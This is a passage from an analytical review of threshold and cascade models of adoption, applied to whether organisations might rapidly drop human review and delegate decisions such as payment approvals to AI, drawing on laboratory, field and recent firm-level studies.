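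All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably do not describe the agents companies would use now. The differences between the models are more informative. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are successive versions in the same family, but under the weaker convention one needed a committed agent to tip it and the other needed none. A company that measured how easily its agents tipped would therefore have to repeat the test after every update.

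In the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, and copies presumably differ much less than people do. If a hundred companies used the same agent to decide when to trust other firms' payment agents without review, their thresholds might lie close together, and nearly all of them could stop reviewing at about the same time. Ashery and colleagues did not test this, and they list groups that mix models as future work.

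### From students to finance departments

These experiments show that other people's choices can cause adoption. How far the results extend to organisations depends on whether they hold with larger groups, higher stakes and slower decisions.

Group size affects the precision of the results more than their direction. In groups of 20 to 30, one person is 3 to 5 per cent of the population and can decide the outcome, as happened in one of Centola and colleagues' trials. In their model, the tipping point is sharper in larger populations. Andreoni and colleagues found that groups of ten switched more often than groups of 20, but their transitions were so drawn out that they earned less than groups in any other condition. An industry with a few large firms may behave more like these small groups than like an economy with thousands of firms.

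Group size also matters because group members met at random, so anyone could influence anyone else, much as in Granovetter's setting. None of the group experiments fixed who could see whom, and Lazzaro and colleagues varied this only in simulations, so this work provides little evidence about Watts's cascade window.

Andreoni and colleagues paid participants an average of $36.10 for a session of less than 75 minutes, far less than a wrongly approved payment can cost a company. In their formula, though, the tipping threshold depends only on the ratio b/p, not on the size of the stakes. Suppose delegating saves a company $100,000 a year (b), and being the odd one out would cost it up to $500,000 in audit work, insurance or lost customers (p). The threshold is then 40 per cent, and it stays there if both figures are ten times larger. If insurers halved the penalty, it would fall to 30 per cent.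 Higher stakes could still matter in ways the formula leaves out, such as by making directors more cautious or requiring a board's approval. When Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the established convention to their model, the minority needed to tip the group grew only slightly.

A more serious difference is that participants acted many times within a session and could reverse a choice in the next round, so a failed attempt did little harm and had no lasting effect. In Centola and colleagues' unsuccessful groups, converts went back to the old name. A company that has dismissed its payment reviewers can't easily go back to using them. If conversions were permanent, a minority of 15 or 20 per cent might slowly accumulate converts until the group tipped, so laboratory results may overstate the minority needed for delegation.

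When Andreoni and colleagues immediately showed participants what the others were choosing, fewer people unexpectedly tried green than in the baseline, apparently because they saw how many still chose blue. A live public count of organisations that delegate to AI might discourage early adopters in the same way if the count started low.

The experiments offer little direct evidence on warning signs. In the groups that tipped at thresholds of 23 and 30 per cent, the share choosing green rose over several periods before the rapid change, so an observer would have had some notice. In the condition with a prize for leaders, early instigators appeared in all six groups, but half never tipped. Andreoni and colleagues suggest using their design to test statistical early-warning signals, but did not do this themselves. The design would suit such a test because researchers could run many groups that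 tip and many that don't, then count the false alarms.

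## Records of real adoption and tests of warning signs

In the laboratory, researchers can ask participants for their thresholds or set the payoffs that produce them. Outside the laboratory, they usually have to infer thresholds from records of who adopted and when. This makes thresholds hard to separate from private reasons for adopting, and it makes warning signs hard to test.

### Family planning in Korean villages

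Granovetter reported an early test by David Dozier (1977), who used records from 23 rural Korean villages that gave the month, if any, in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier took each woman's threshold from her place in the order of adoption. In 18 villages, he used regression to relate these thresholds to the women's characteristics. He then used the equations to predict the distribution of thresholds in the other five villages, and ran the threshold model on those distributions to predict how many women would adopt.

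Dozier compared the results with ordinary regression predictions that ignored thresholds. When the regression explained less than half the variance in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than the ordinary method. Once the regression explained slightly more than half, the threshold model did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right.

Such a sudden improvement is plausible near a critical point. A regression's fitted values vary less than the actual thresholds because they leave out the variation the regression cannot explain. Suppose thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points, so that nearly everyone adopts. If the regression explains 50 per cent of the variance, the fitted values have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the model wrongly predicts that adoption will stop at about 4 per cent. If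 it explains 55 per cent, the standard deviation is 12.6 points, and the model correctly predicts nearly full adoption. If this was the cause, adding the unexplained variation back would have helped, but it is unclear whether Dozier did so.

The test had only five villages to predict. Granovetter also warned that some variables in the equations could not have been measured before the period began. If a woman approved of family planning in 1973 because she had been using it since 1966, her attitude would "predict" her early adoption without having caused it.

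The deeper problem, as Granovetter admitted, is circularity. Thresholds taken from the order of adoption will always reproduce that order, whatever the women's real reasons were. Dozier partly avoided this by predicting adoption in villages he had not used to fit the equations. But good predictions for those villages could also mean that women in all the villages had the same private motives.

The sociologist Thomas Valente later measured thresholds against each person's own contacts instead of the whole community. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), he found that early adopters were more likely to have very low thresholds. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because early adopters usually have few contacts who have already adopted.

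*Network Influences on Behavior*, Dyal's summary of a lecture by Valente, describes a more direct test on three classic sets of records. For each year, Valente asked whether people with more adopting contacts were more likely to adopt, after controlling for time and personal characteristics. Among Brazilian farmers, exposure to adopters multiplied the likelihood of adoption by 2.16. The figure was 1.16 for the Korean women, which was not statistically significant, and 0.94 for doctors adopting a new drug. Having more sons and seeing more of the media campaign did significantly affect adoption among the Korean women.

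The women may have responded to the village as a whole, so this doesn't refute Dozier. Their likelihood of adopting rose over time, and Valente's control for time would absorb any influence that grew in the same way across villages. But the Korean records are only weak evidence that the women were responding to one another.

Valente also studied governments, which resemble companies more than villagers do. He and his colleagues examined when countries ratified the international tobacco-control treaty, using complete dates and networks that changed over time. In some of these networks, exposure to other countries' ratifications predicted a country's own ratification.

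### What adoption dates leave out

Even if influence is real, the date of adoption usually gives only an upper limit on a person's threshold. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three people who all know one another. One has a threshold of 0 and the other two have thresholds of 1. The person with a threshold of 0 adopts first, followed by one of the others. By the time the last person adopts, two contacts have already done so, and a researcher who counts adopting contacts will record that person's threshold as 2 instead of 1.

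Suppose an organisation reviews every January whether to delegate its payments to AI. It declined last January, when two of its peers had delegated, and accepts this January, when six have. Its threshold is 3, 4, 5 or 6, but the usual method records 6. To find the lower limit, a researcher must know when the organisation considered delegating and declined.

The resulting errors can be large. In one simulation, Berry and colleagues gave everyone except the initial adopters a threshold of 20 per cent of their contacts. The usual method produced estimates spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and about a tenth of people seemed to need all their contacts to adopt first. A regulator using this method would think organisations were much harder to persuade than they really are, and so would underestimate the risk of a cascade.

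Berry and colleagues then studied 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users. About 21 per cent of adoptions by people with at least one adopting contact had an uncertain threshold, even though every tweet carried a time stamp. The researchers calculated how the chance of adopting changed with the number of adopting contacts, first using the highest possible threshold for each person and then the lowest. For 19 of the 50 hashtags, the two calculations gave opposite results on whether a second adopting contact made adoption more likely.

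The problem was worse when adopters were tightly connected and adopted within a short time, which is when a cascade would be of most interest. Berry and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertain thresholds from those that are precisely known. In their simulations this removed most of the error, but it relied on a measured characteristic, such as wealth, that helped predict thresholds. Companies' thresholds might not follow any such characteristic closely.

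### Paid services on Skype

Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, had much better data on a much larger network. They tracked purchases of credit for calling telephones through Skype, the internet-calling service, for 89 months from 2004. The network had about 510 million registered users and 4.4 billion confirmed contacts, with a mean degree of 8.56. For each buyer, the researchers calculated the fraction of contacts who had already bought credit.

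These measured thresholds averaged 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Most were low, but some were very high. The distribution was similar for people with few and many contacts, so Karsai and colleagues concluded that buyers responded to the share of their contacts who had adopted, not the number. That conclusion would support the upper edge of Watts's cascade window, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could also arise if people bought credit for private reasons. If a tenth of everyone's contacts had already bought it, the measured share would be about a tenth for people with few contacts and people with many.

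On Skype, people with no adopting contacts kept buying credit at a roughly constant rate, and each of them set off at most a small group of buyers who had one adopting contact. Buyers with several adopting contacts then connected these groups into one very large cluster, and the growing number of these buyers made adoption accelerate. In Watts's model, by contrast, the cascade grows from one seed and a large vulnerable cluster.

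Adoption was nevertheless slow. After about seven years, fewer than 6 per cent of active users had bought credit. Karsai and colleagues explain this by adding to the threshold model a steady flow of people who adopt unprompted and a share of people who never adopt. They could not observe that share, so they chose the value that best matched the model's largest cluster of buyers to the real one in size, which was 73 per cent. The model then also gave roughly the right speed of adoption and the right depth for the small groups, neither of which they had used to choose the share.

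By Watts's cascade condition, this many refusers would prevent any single buyer from setting off a global cascade. With the measured degrees and thresholds, the gain ratio on a random network would be about 2 if everyone were willing to adopt, well above the 1 needed for a global cascade. If 73 per cent never adopted, it would fall to about 0.5, and adoption would depend on new unprompted buyers arriving steadily. In the simulations, adoption was rapid when fewer than 60 per cent of people were refusers and slowest at about 80 per cent.

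The same could happen with payments if most organisations were legally barred from delegating or had no interest in it. A change in the law that made refusers willing would then add potential adopters and could also raise the gain ratio above 1.

### Influence or similarity

Contacts often adopt at similar times without influencing each other, because friends resemble each other, live in the same places and see the same advertising. On Skype, buyers' contacts were on average about three times as likely to have bought credit as active users were even at the end. This strong clustering could come from influence, similarity or both.

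Karsai and colleagues tried to distinguish influence from similarity by randomly shuffling the purchase dates among the buyers. They argued that if friends bought credit only because they had similar tastes, the order in which they bought should not matter, so shuffling should change little. After shuffling, many more buyers had no contact who had bought before them. The researchers concluded that influence dominated, though similarity probably also played a part.

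This test rules out lasting similarity as the only explanation, but not shared events. If Skype cut its prices in one country, friends there might buy credit within weeks of each other, and shuffling would break up that pattern just as it would break up real influence. The researchers left out links between people who adopted at the same time, but friends can respond to a shared event on different days. If the accounting-software firm switched on automatic approval for forty customers over several months, the result would also look like influence in the shuffling test.

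Another approach is matching, in which a researcher pairs each person who has adopting friends with a similar person who has none and compares how often they adopt. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reviews a 2009 study that did this with 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. The study found that earlier methods had overestimated peer influence on the adoption of a mobile service. Matching can account only for characteristics that the researcher has measured, so the estimate of peer influence could still include some effect of similarity between friends.

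Randomly deciding which people see that others have adopted would give a firmer answer. The 2018 review includes such an experiment, in which seeing others' activity made people more likely to share. But the experimenters randomised only whether people saw any activity, not how many examples they saw. Berry and colleagues point out that randomising the number would also avoid the problem of uncertain thresholds. A software vendor could do this with delegation by randomly varying how many existing users it shows each potential customer, provided the numbers were true.

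The review also found that adoption rates at different numbers of adopting contacts consistently differed by less than a factor of five. If everyone had the same fixed threshold, the rate would jump from zero to 100% at that threshold. Real populations therefore either have mixed thresholds or respond with some randomness, as Macy and Evtushenko assumed.

### How large observed cascades are

Watts ended his 2002 paper by calling for data on how often cascades occur in real networks, how large they are and how long they last. Social media later provided a lot of this data. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) covers about a billion cases of people sharing news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter.

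Large cascades were very rare. According to University of Pennsylvania lecture slides on the study, about 350,000 items had more than 100 retweets, out of 1.4 billion observations. That is roughly one in 4,000 if each observation is a separate item. Most cascades ended within one step of the person who started them, according to an abstract for LIP6's *Séminaire Complex Networks*.

Goel and colleagues also measured how each item spread, using structural virality, the average distance in links between any two people in a cascade. It is about 2 when one account reaches everyone directly and higher when the item passes through many people in turn. It was usually low, even for very popular items, which suggests that popularity depended mostly on the largest single broadcast. *This is Viral*, a Messy Matters blog post about the research, reports only hundreds of truly viral items among more than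 a billion.

Smaller studies agree that large cascades are rare. *Social Contagion* (2012) reports that stories on Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg could reach thousands of users but spread to less than 1 per cent of the network. In *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), which covers the Irish abortion referendum, most retweet cascades were small, and many consisted of a single retweet. None of these cascades would be global in Watts's sense.

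*A Large-Scale Study of the Twitter Follower Network* (2021) examined cascades of at least 20 tweets about prescription-drug abuse and found that their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.06. On that pattern, cascades of at least 2,000 tweets would be about 130 times rarer than cascades of at least 20, and every size in between would occur. This resembles the sparse edge of Watts's window, not the dense edge, where cascades were either small or total.

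Delegation may well behave differently. Sharing a post carries almost no risk, and people rarely need to see a second person share it before they do, whereas a company that delegates its payments takes on a lasting risk. The records also combine many different posts, some far more appealing than others, while Watts varied only the seed. The finding about broadcasts may carry over better, because a software vendor that persuades 500 customers directly is more like a celebrity with many followers than a chain of firms copying one another.

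Krueger and colleagues describe a possible warning sign in cascade sizes, drawn from materials science. When a bundle of fibres carries a growing load, each fibre breaks at its own threshold and passes its load to the others, so the problem has the same structure as Granovetter's model. If the fibres are nearly identical, the bundle can fail abruptly without earlier cascades. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually. Between these extremes, cascades of breakages grow larger as total failure approaches. By analogy, small waves of delegation might grow before a large one if organisations differ moderately. If they all rely on the same software and advisers, there might be no earlier waves.

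### Predicting growth after a cascade has started

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, tested whether the early stages of a cascade reveal how far it will go. They followed public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 for 28 days each. Most photos are hardly shared, so predicting that every cascade would be small would almost always be right. The researchers therefore asked whether a photo that had been shared five times would reach ten shares. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

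Predictions of whether a photo's shares would double were correct 79.5 per cent of the time across 150,572 photos. The speed of the first few shares was the most useful information, giving 78.0 per cent accuracy on its own, while the photo's content gave only 55.8 per cent. Accuracy improved as cascades grew, so predicting whether 25 shares would become 50 was easier than predicting whether five would become ten.

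This is a real success, but doubling is a modest target. If about half of all cascades double at each stage, only about one in 256 photos with five shares will reach 1,280. A forecaster who could identify those photos and rule out the others with 80 per cent accuracy would flag about 52 of every 256, and at most one of the 52 would reach 1,280. Cheng and colleagues found that outcomes were harder to tell apart among cascades that were bound to become large. Every extra share they observed kept improving the predictions, so there was no early point at which most of the useful information was already available.

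They also looked at identical photos that different people had uploaded, much as Salganik and colleagues had compared separate copies of one music market. The same photo could do very well when one person uploaded it and badly when another did. Yet when they observed the early shares of ten cascades of the same photo, they picked the largest 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Success can therefore be hard to predict before a cascade starts but easier to predict soon afterwards.

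*A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) adds that the shape of a cascade's early stages becomes less informative as the cascade grows. Among posts on the Chinese platform Weibo with more than 3,000 shares, promotion by organisations or celebrities with many followers was one of the main reasons for success. The equivalent in delegation would be a bank requiring its suppliers to accept automatic payments, which might not be predictable from early adoptions.

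Speed may also predict the spread of delegation less well than it predicts the spread of photos. A photo that spreads slowly usually has little appeal, but in Granovetter's model adoption just past the critical point slows down before it accelerates. If companies review their controls once a year, recording the first five adoptions could take years.

### Preferences that people hide

All these methods rely on visible behaviour. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because many citizens who disliked their governments had supported them in public to avoid the danger of open opposition. Kuran called this preference falsification. In his model, each person had a threshold, the amount of public opposition at which the discomfort of pretending outweighed the danger of speaking out.

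These thresholds could fall for years without changing public behaviour. A person who had needed half the population to protest first might come to need only a fifth, but would still stay at home while hardly anyone was protesting. Once opposition grew enough to reach the lowest of these thresholds, each new protester made it safer for others to join. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the East German revolution in which about three-quarters of respondents said it had taken them completely by surprise.

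The same problem arises in Granovetter's model even if nobody hides anything on purpose. The adoption share depends only on thresholds at or below its current level. Suppose ten of 100 organisations delegate and the other ninety have a threshold of 60. If those thresholds all fall to 11, the share stays at 10% and fluctuates no more than before. The change becomes visible only when an eleventh organisation delegates, which also starts the cascade.

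Concealment makes this worse because people may not answer surveys truthfully. A finance director who has publicly promised customers that a person checks every payment might not admit in a survey that the company would drop the checks if three competitors did so first. Anonymity would reduce this problem but probably not remove it. Some companies might also claim to have automated their payments while employees still check them, so recorded adoption would rise before actual delegation did.

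Kuran's explanation is hard to test because private preferences become visible mainly after a revolution, when people have reasons to claim that they always opposed the old government. Some cascades may still be predictable under his argument. Where people risk little by being honest, as may be the case with much office software, confidential surveys could reveal low thresholds that their behaviour does not show.

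### Tests for slowing down in social data

Researchers have looked for critical slowing down in a few kinds of social data. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, studied attitudes to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They collected tweets about the vaccine, identified where each came from and used machine learning to classify the opinions in them. They also used data on Google searches about measles.

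Pananos and colleagues found signs of slowing down in California and in the United States as a whole, which began to grow several years before the 2014–15 measles outbreak at Disneyland. After the outbreak, the signs reversed and recovery from disturbances became faster. They interpret this as a population that approached a tipping point, beyond which far fewer people would vaccinate, and then moved away when the outbreak reminded people of the danger. Their mathematical model of vaccination and disease produces the same pattern.

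A lead time of several years would be very useful, but here it is the time before the outbreak, and vaccination never collapsed. The signal could have been a correct warning of a collapse that the outbreak then averted, or a false alarm. One episode cannot show which, and California and the whole country are not independent cases. The number of people tweeting about vaccines also changed over the period, and that alone would affect how much the average opinion fluctuated.

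Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2023), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market*, looked for a tipping point that many people would welcome. They measured the daily share of advertisement views on a British car-sales website that went to electric cars from 2018 to 2023. When petrol prices rose suddenly, this share jumped, then fell back towards its earlier level.

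The researchers found that electric cars' share of views took longer to fall back as time went on, and that its variance and autocorrelation increased. Theory predicts all three changes as petrol cars lose their dominance of the market. But the share was also rising, and the variance of a small share rises with the share itself. If the share grew from 2 to 6 per cent, random fluctuations alone would make the variance almost three times as large. The slower return is better evidence, although it may have happened simply because later rises in petrol prices lasted longer.

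The study could not establish a lead time because the market had not tipped when these signs began to appear in the records. Views are also an imperfect measure of purchases. For delegation, a comparable measure would be how many companies try automatic payments after labour costs rise, and how quickly they return to human review.

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European stock-market indices and found no slowing down before the major crashes of the past century, though variability did rise. These crashes may not be tipping points of the kind the theory describes. An analyst who waited for slowing down would have missed them, and one who relied on variability would have needed to know how often it rose without a crash.

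### Cases that researchers choose because they tipped

The largest gap in this evidence concerns false alarms. An industry's autocorrelation might stay at 0.39, the value for a threshold standard deviation of 11 points. If an analyst estimated it from 50 rounds and then from the next 50, the second estimate would be at least 0.2 higher by chance in about one case in seven. Among 100 such stable industries, about 14 would seem to be approaching a tipping point. An analyst who could choose among several indicators, or between different ways of removing the long-term trend, would find more false alarms.

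Studying only industries known to have tipped adds another bias. Suppose 100 organisations have thresholds with a standard deviation of 12 points, and about four delegate. By chance, a few more delegate in successive rounds, which takes the total past nine and leads the rest to follow. The records just before the cascade will show a large swing in one direction, which increases both the variance and the autocorrelation. An analyst could take this for a warning, although conditions had not changed and many identical industries had similar swings without tipping. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described this problem in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012).

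A fair test would fix the indicator and the alarm level in advance and include industries that did not tip. The studies of vaccine opinions and electric cars each followed one population, so neither could do this. Dozier's test of the threshold model came closer, because he had several villages and checked his predictions against places he had not used to make them.

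## Evidence on whether AI delegation depends on what others do

The field records described so far concern contraception, phone credit, photographs and electric cars, but studies from 2025 and 2026 look at AI directly. Their results are mixed. In one large experiment, firms that learned how many competitors were investing in AI planned to invest more. An earlier experiment found no clear effect on AI adoption. Engineers are more likely to try an AI tool when their colleagues use it, but colleagues often have the same manager and do similar work, which could also explain the pattern. Almost all of these studies measure the use of AI, not delegation, in which nobody reviews each decision. Delegation appears to be much less common, and researchers know much less about it.

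### Using AI and delegating to it

Threshold models need a yes-or-no choice, so the definition of adoption matters. The longest official series on AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) gives 20 per cent for the first months of 2026.

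All these figures come from one question, which the Census Bureau changed in November 2025. The Bureau had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, the old question gave 10 per cent in September 2025. Joining the two series would show adoption rising by nearly three-quarters in two months, which looks like tipping but comes from the change in wording.

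In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) recalls a September 2025 chart of the old series that also suggested AI adoption was slowing at large companies. His updated chart shows steady growth on the new question for firms of every size.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they sample different people and measure different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that paid for an AI product. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended Goldman's small-business programme and are probably more interested in new tools than most owners. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption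 statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* summarises a McKinsey survey on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

| What counts as adoption | Who | When | Share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in any business function | US businesses with employees | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6 | Kent Applied |
| AI in any business function | US firms with 250 or more staff | Oct 2026 | 40.7 | Willison |
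| Paying for an AI product | Businesses | Sept 2026 | over 50 | St. Louis Fed |
| Actively using AI | Firms in four countries | Early 2026 | 69 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Using AI | Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Aug 2026 | 86 | The Tribune |
| AI fully integrated into core operations | The same alumni | Aug 2026 | 15 | The Tribune |
| Scaling AI agents | Organisations with revenue over $1 billion | 2026 | 40 | Fullstory |

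None of these figures measures delegation itself. The closest is probably the share of large organisations that are scaling agents, which rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but it does not show whether people check what the agents do. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Fullstory's own survey found that 80 per cent of professionals who work on websites and apps spend more time on review, which is the opposite of delegation.

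Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, when 18 per cent of firms used AI. Two-thirds of those firms used it only to help people with existing tasks. At most a third, or about 6 per cent of all firms, had AI replacing a task or doing a new one. This is a rough upper limit on delegation, since a person may still have checked the AI's work. Most users also limited AI to three functions or fewer, so a firm may delegate in one function and not in another. The models' assumption of a yes-or-no choice seems reasonable for a narrow class of decisions, such as approving payments under $1,000, but not for "adopting AI".

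### Firms and their competitors

Randomised experiments are the best way to rule out common causes, such as a new model or a fall in prices, because these affect treated and untreated firms alike. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran one inside a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms for *The Innovation Race*. They asked each firm what share of its competitors had adopted advanced technologies (AI and robotics), then told a randomly chosen half the true figure for firms of the same size and sector. Firms had underestimated that figure by 24.6 percentage points on average.

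The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent. So roughly 7 per cent of firms had a threshold for robots between the adoption rate they would have expected without the information and the rate they expected with it. This is a direct measurement of a small part of F, the distribution of thresholds in Granovetter's model, which cannot be recovered from records of adoption dates.

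Cullen and colleagues also estimated that each additional percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raises a firm's chance of planning to adopt robots by 0.704 points. If that slope held at every level, each additional adopter would lead to about 3.4 adopters in total, including the first, and adoption could not jump suddenly. But the experiment covers only the range of beliefs that the information changed, and F could be steeper elsewhere.

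For AI, the effect was 2.1 points for predictive systems and −0.2 for generative ones. Neither differed significantly from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out influence. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend to 7.4 and 5.1 points. Dividing these by the 8.1-point change in beliefs gives slopes of about 0.9 and 0.6, so influence could be almost strong enough to cause tipping for predictive AI. Beliefs about robots and AI together may also be a poor measure of beliefs about AI alone.

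Cullen and colleagues suggest that competitors' use of AI sends a weaker signal than their use of robots because many competitors are only experimenting with AI. If so, firms might respond more strongly once their rivals visibly rely on AI for something important, but nobody has tested this.

A later experiment did find an effect for AI. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries using a European Central Bank survey. About 28 per cent of similar firms had invested in AI, but the surveyed firms underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points on average. Half received the correct figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy.

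Firms that received the figures planned to spend 10.13 per cent of their investment on AI over the next year, compared with 8.33 per cent for the others. The two groups had not differed in their earlier use of AI. The effect came mainly from firms that had underestimated their competitors most. Each additional percentage point in the share of domestic competitors investing in AI raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.570 points. Foreign competitors had no significant effect.

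The two experiments may not conflict. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm would adopt AI at all, whereas Baumann and colleagues asked how much it would spend, which can rise among firms that already use AI. Competitors could therefore deepen the use of AI without adding many users. Because 0.570 describes spending rather than adoption, it is not a slope of F and can't be used to calculate a chain of adopters. In the model behind the experiment, firms respond to one another smoothly and too weakly to produce more than one equilibrium, so the model excludes tipping by assumption.

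Both studies show that firms greatly underestimate how many others have adopted AI. In Granovetter's equation, underestimating adoption by 14 points has the same effect as raising every threshold by 14 points. Publishing accurate figures removes part of that effect. Firms in the second experiment gave about a third of the weight to the new information and two-thirds to their earlier belief, so their estimate of domestic adoption rose by 4.3 points. If delegation is less visible than AI investment, firms may underestimate it by more, and publishing a figure could have a larger effect.

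Firms might respond to competitors because they fear falling behind or because they learn from them that the technology works. Baumann and colleagues found stronger effects in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms are responding to competition. Cullen and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for robots in more concentrated markets, although the difference could be due to chance. The reason firms respond affects how easily delegation could reverse.

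Firms in the simulations by Almirall and colleagues copied visibly successful rivals, but this mechanism seems weak at present because it depended on adopters growing several times as fast as other firms. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average they expected a productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. A euro-area study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that firms using AI heavily expected faster growth in turnover, but that there was no significant overall difference in productivity.

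Both experiments measured plans, which firms may not carry out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the share of American businesses expecting to use AI was, on average, within 2 percentage points of the share that did so six months later. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result is for industries as a whole, so individual firms could still have changed their minds in both directions.

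### Colleagues and managers

Researchers can observe who uses a tool and who works with whom within a company. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They recorded when each engineer first opened Copilot CLI, a tool that lets an AI agent write and run code, and compared engineers by the share of their colleagues who had used it in the previous two weeks.

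Engineers who saw at least a quarter of their regular code reviewers using the tool had 54 per cent higher odds of trying it than those who saw none. The odds were 82 per cent higher if the engineer's manager used it. They were 216 per cent higher, the largest difference, if at least a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager used it. For an engineer, that would be the difference between a 2 per cent and about a 6 per cent chance of trying the tool in a given week.

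The study covers every eligible engineer, so its record of non-adopters is unusually good. It also compares engineers in the same week and adjusts for differences between large divisions, which removes the effect of events that reached the whole company at once. It cannot remove the effect of events that reached only part of a division, such as a senior manager asking several teams to try the tool. This is a real concern because the strongest association was with people who shared a senior manager. If engineers were mainly copying people they worked with, one might expect their code reviewers to matter most. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use spread primarily through social networks, but the design does not support a claim that strong.

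According to Process Excellence Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more*, the polling company Gallup claims that employees are about twice as likely to adopt AI when their leaders use it, and nearly three times as likely when a trusted colleague does. People often trust colleagues who resemble them, so this comparison has the same problem as the records of friends on Skype.

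Evidence on how people work gives less support to peer effects. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) examined workers who received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Their work patterns changed in much the same way whether few or many of their close coworkers also had it. The larger changes were in things a worker could adjust alone. Replacing a review procedure normally requires several people to agree, so delegation may spread more slowly than personal use of an assistant.

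### Mandates, releases and similar work

Employers can also produce rapid adoption by ordering it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The company paid for unlimited use of the tools.

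Most adopters started using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, in the wave that followed, and the share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. Much of this growth has an obvious cause other than imitation, although it looks like a successful cascade on a graph. Everyone was responding to the same instruction, like the people in Max Weber's example who open their umbrellas when it rains. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers with enough data for the main analysis never used the tools, so the instruction did not reduce everyone's threshold to zero.

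New models are another shared cause. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of that release. When they tested a fictitious release in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Output was rising throughout, so any date they chose would have appeared to have an effect.

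Mandates may also spread between firms. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made using AI effectively a basic expectation of its employees and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. If executives issue such orders because their competitors have, firms would have thresholds even though their employees are only following instructions. A study that treated every employee as an independent adopter would then mistake influence between firms for influence between employees.

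Workers may also adopt AI at similar rates because they do similar work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that an occupation's suitability for generative AI strongly predicts whether European workers use it, even after adjusting for country, skills and industry. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds the same pattern in South Korea, where 51.8 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Neither result rules out influence between colleagues. But people in the same team usually have the same occupation, so their similar work must explain some of what looks like contagion among them.

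The national adoption curve cannot show whether firms' use of AI depends on what other firms do. If every American firm that did not use AI had a 0.87 per cent chance each month of starting, whatever the others did, adoption would have risen from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent between November 2025 and early October 2026. A model in which adoption depends entirely on contact with existing users also fits those two figures. Between those dates, the two curves differ by at most about a third of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in a survey with rounding and sampling error.

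### Decisions without a human reviewer

The best evidence on delegation itself comes from software, where companies record whether a person reviewed each change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share of changes on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

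Nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer, up from about a ninth. This is close to delegation, although a developer still submitted each change and may have read it carefully. The company saw no obvious decline in quality, as it reversed changes no more often than before, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects.

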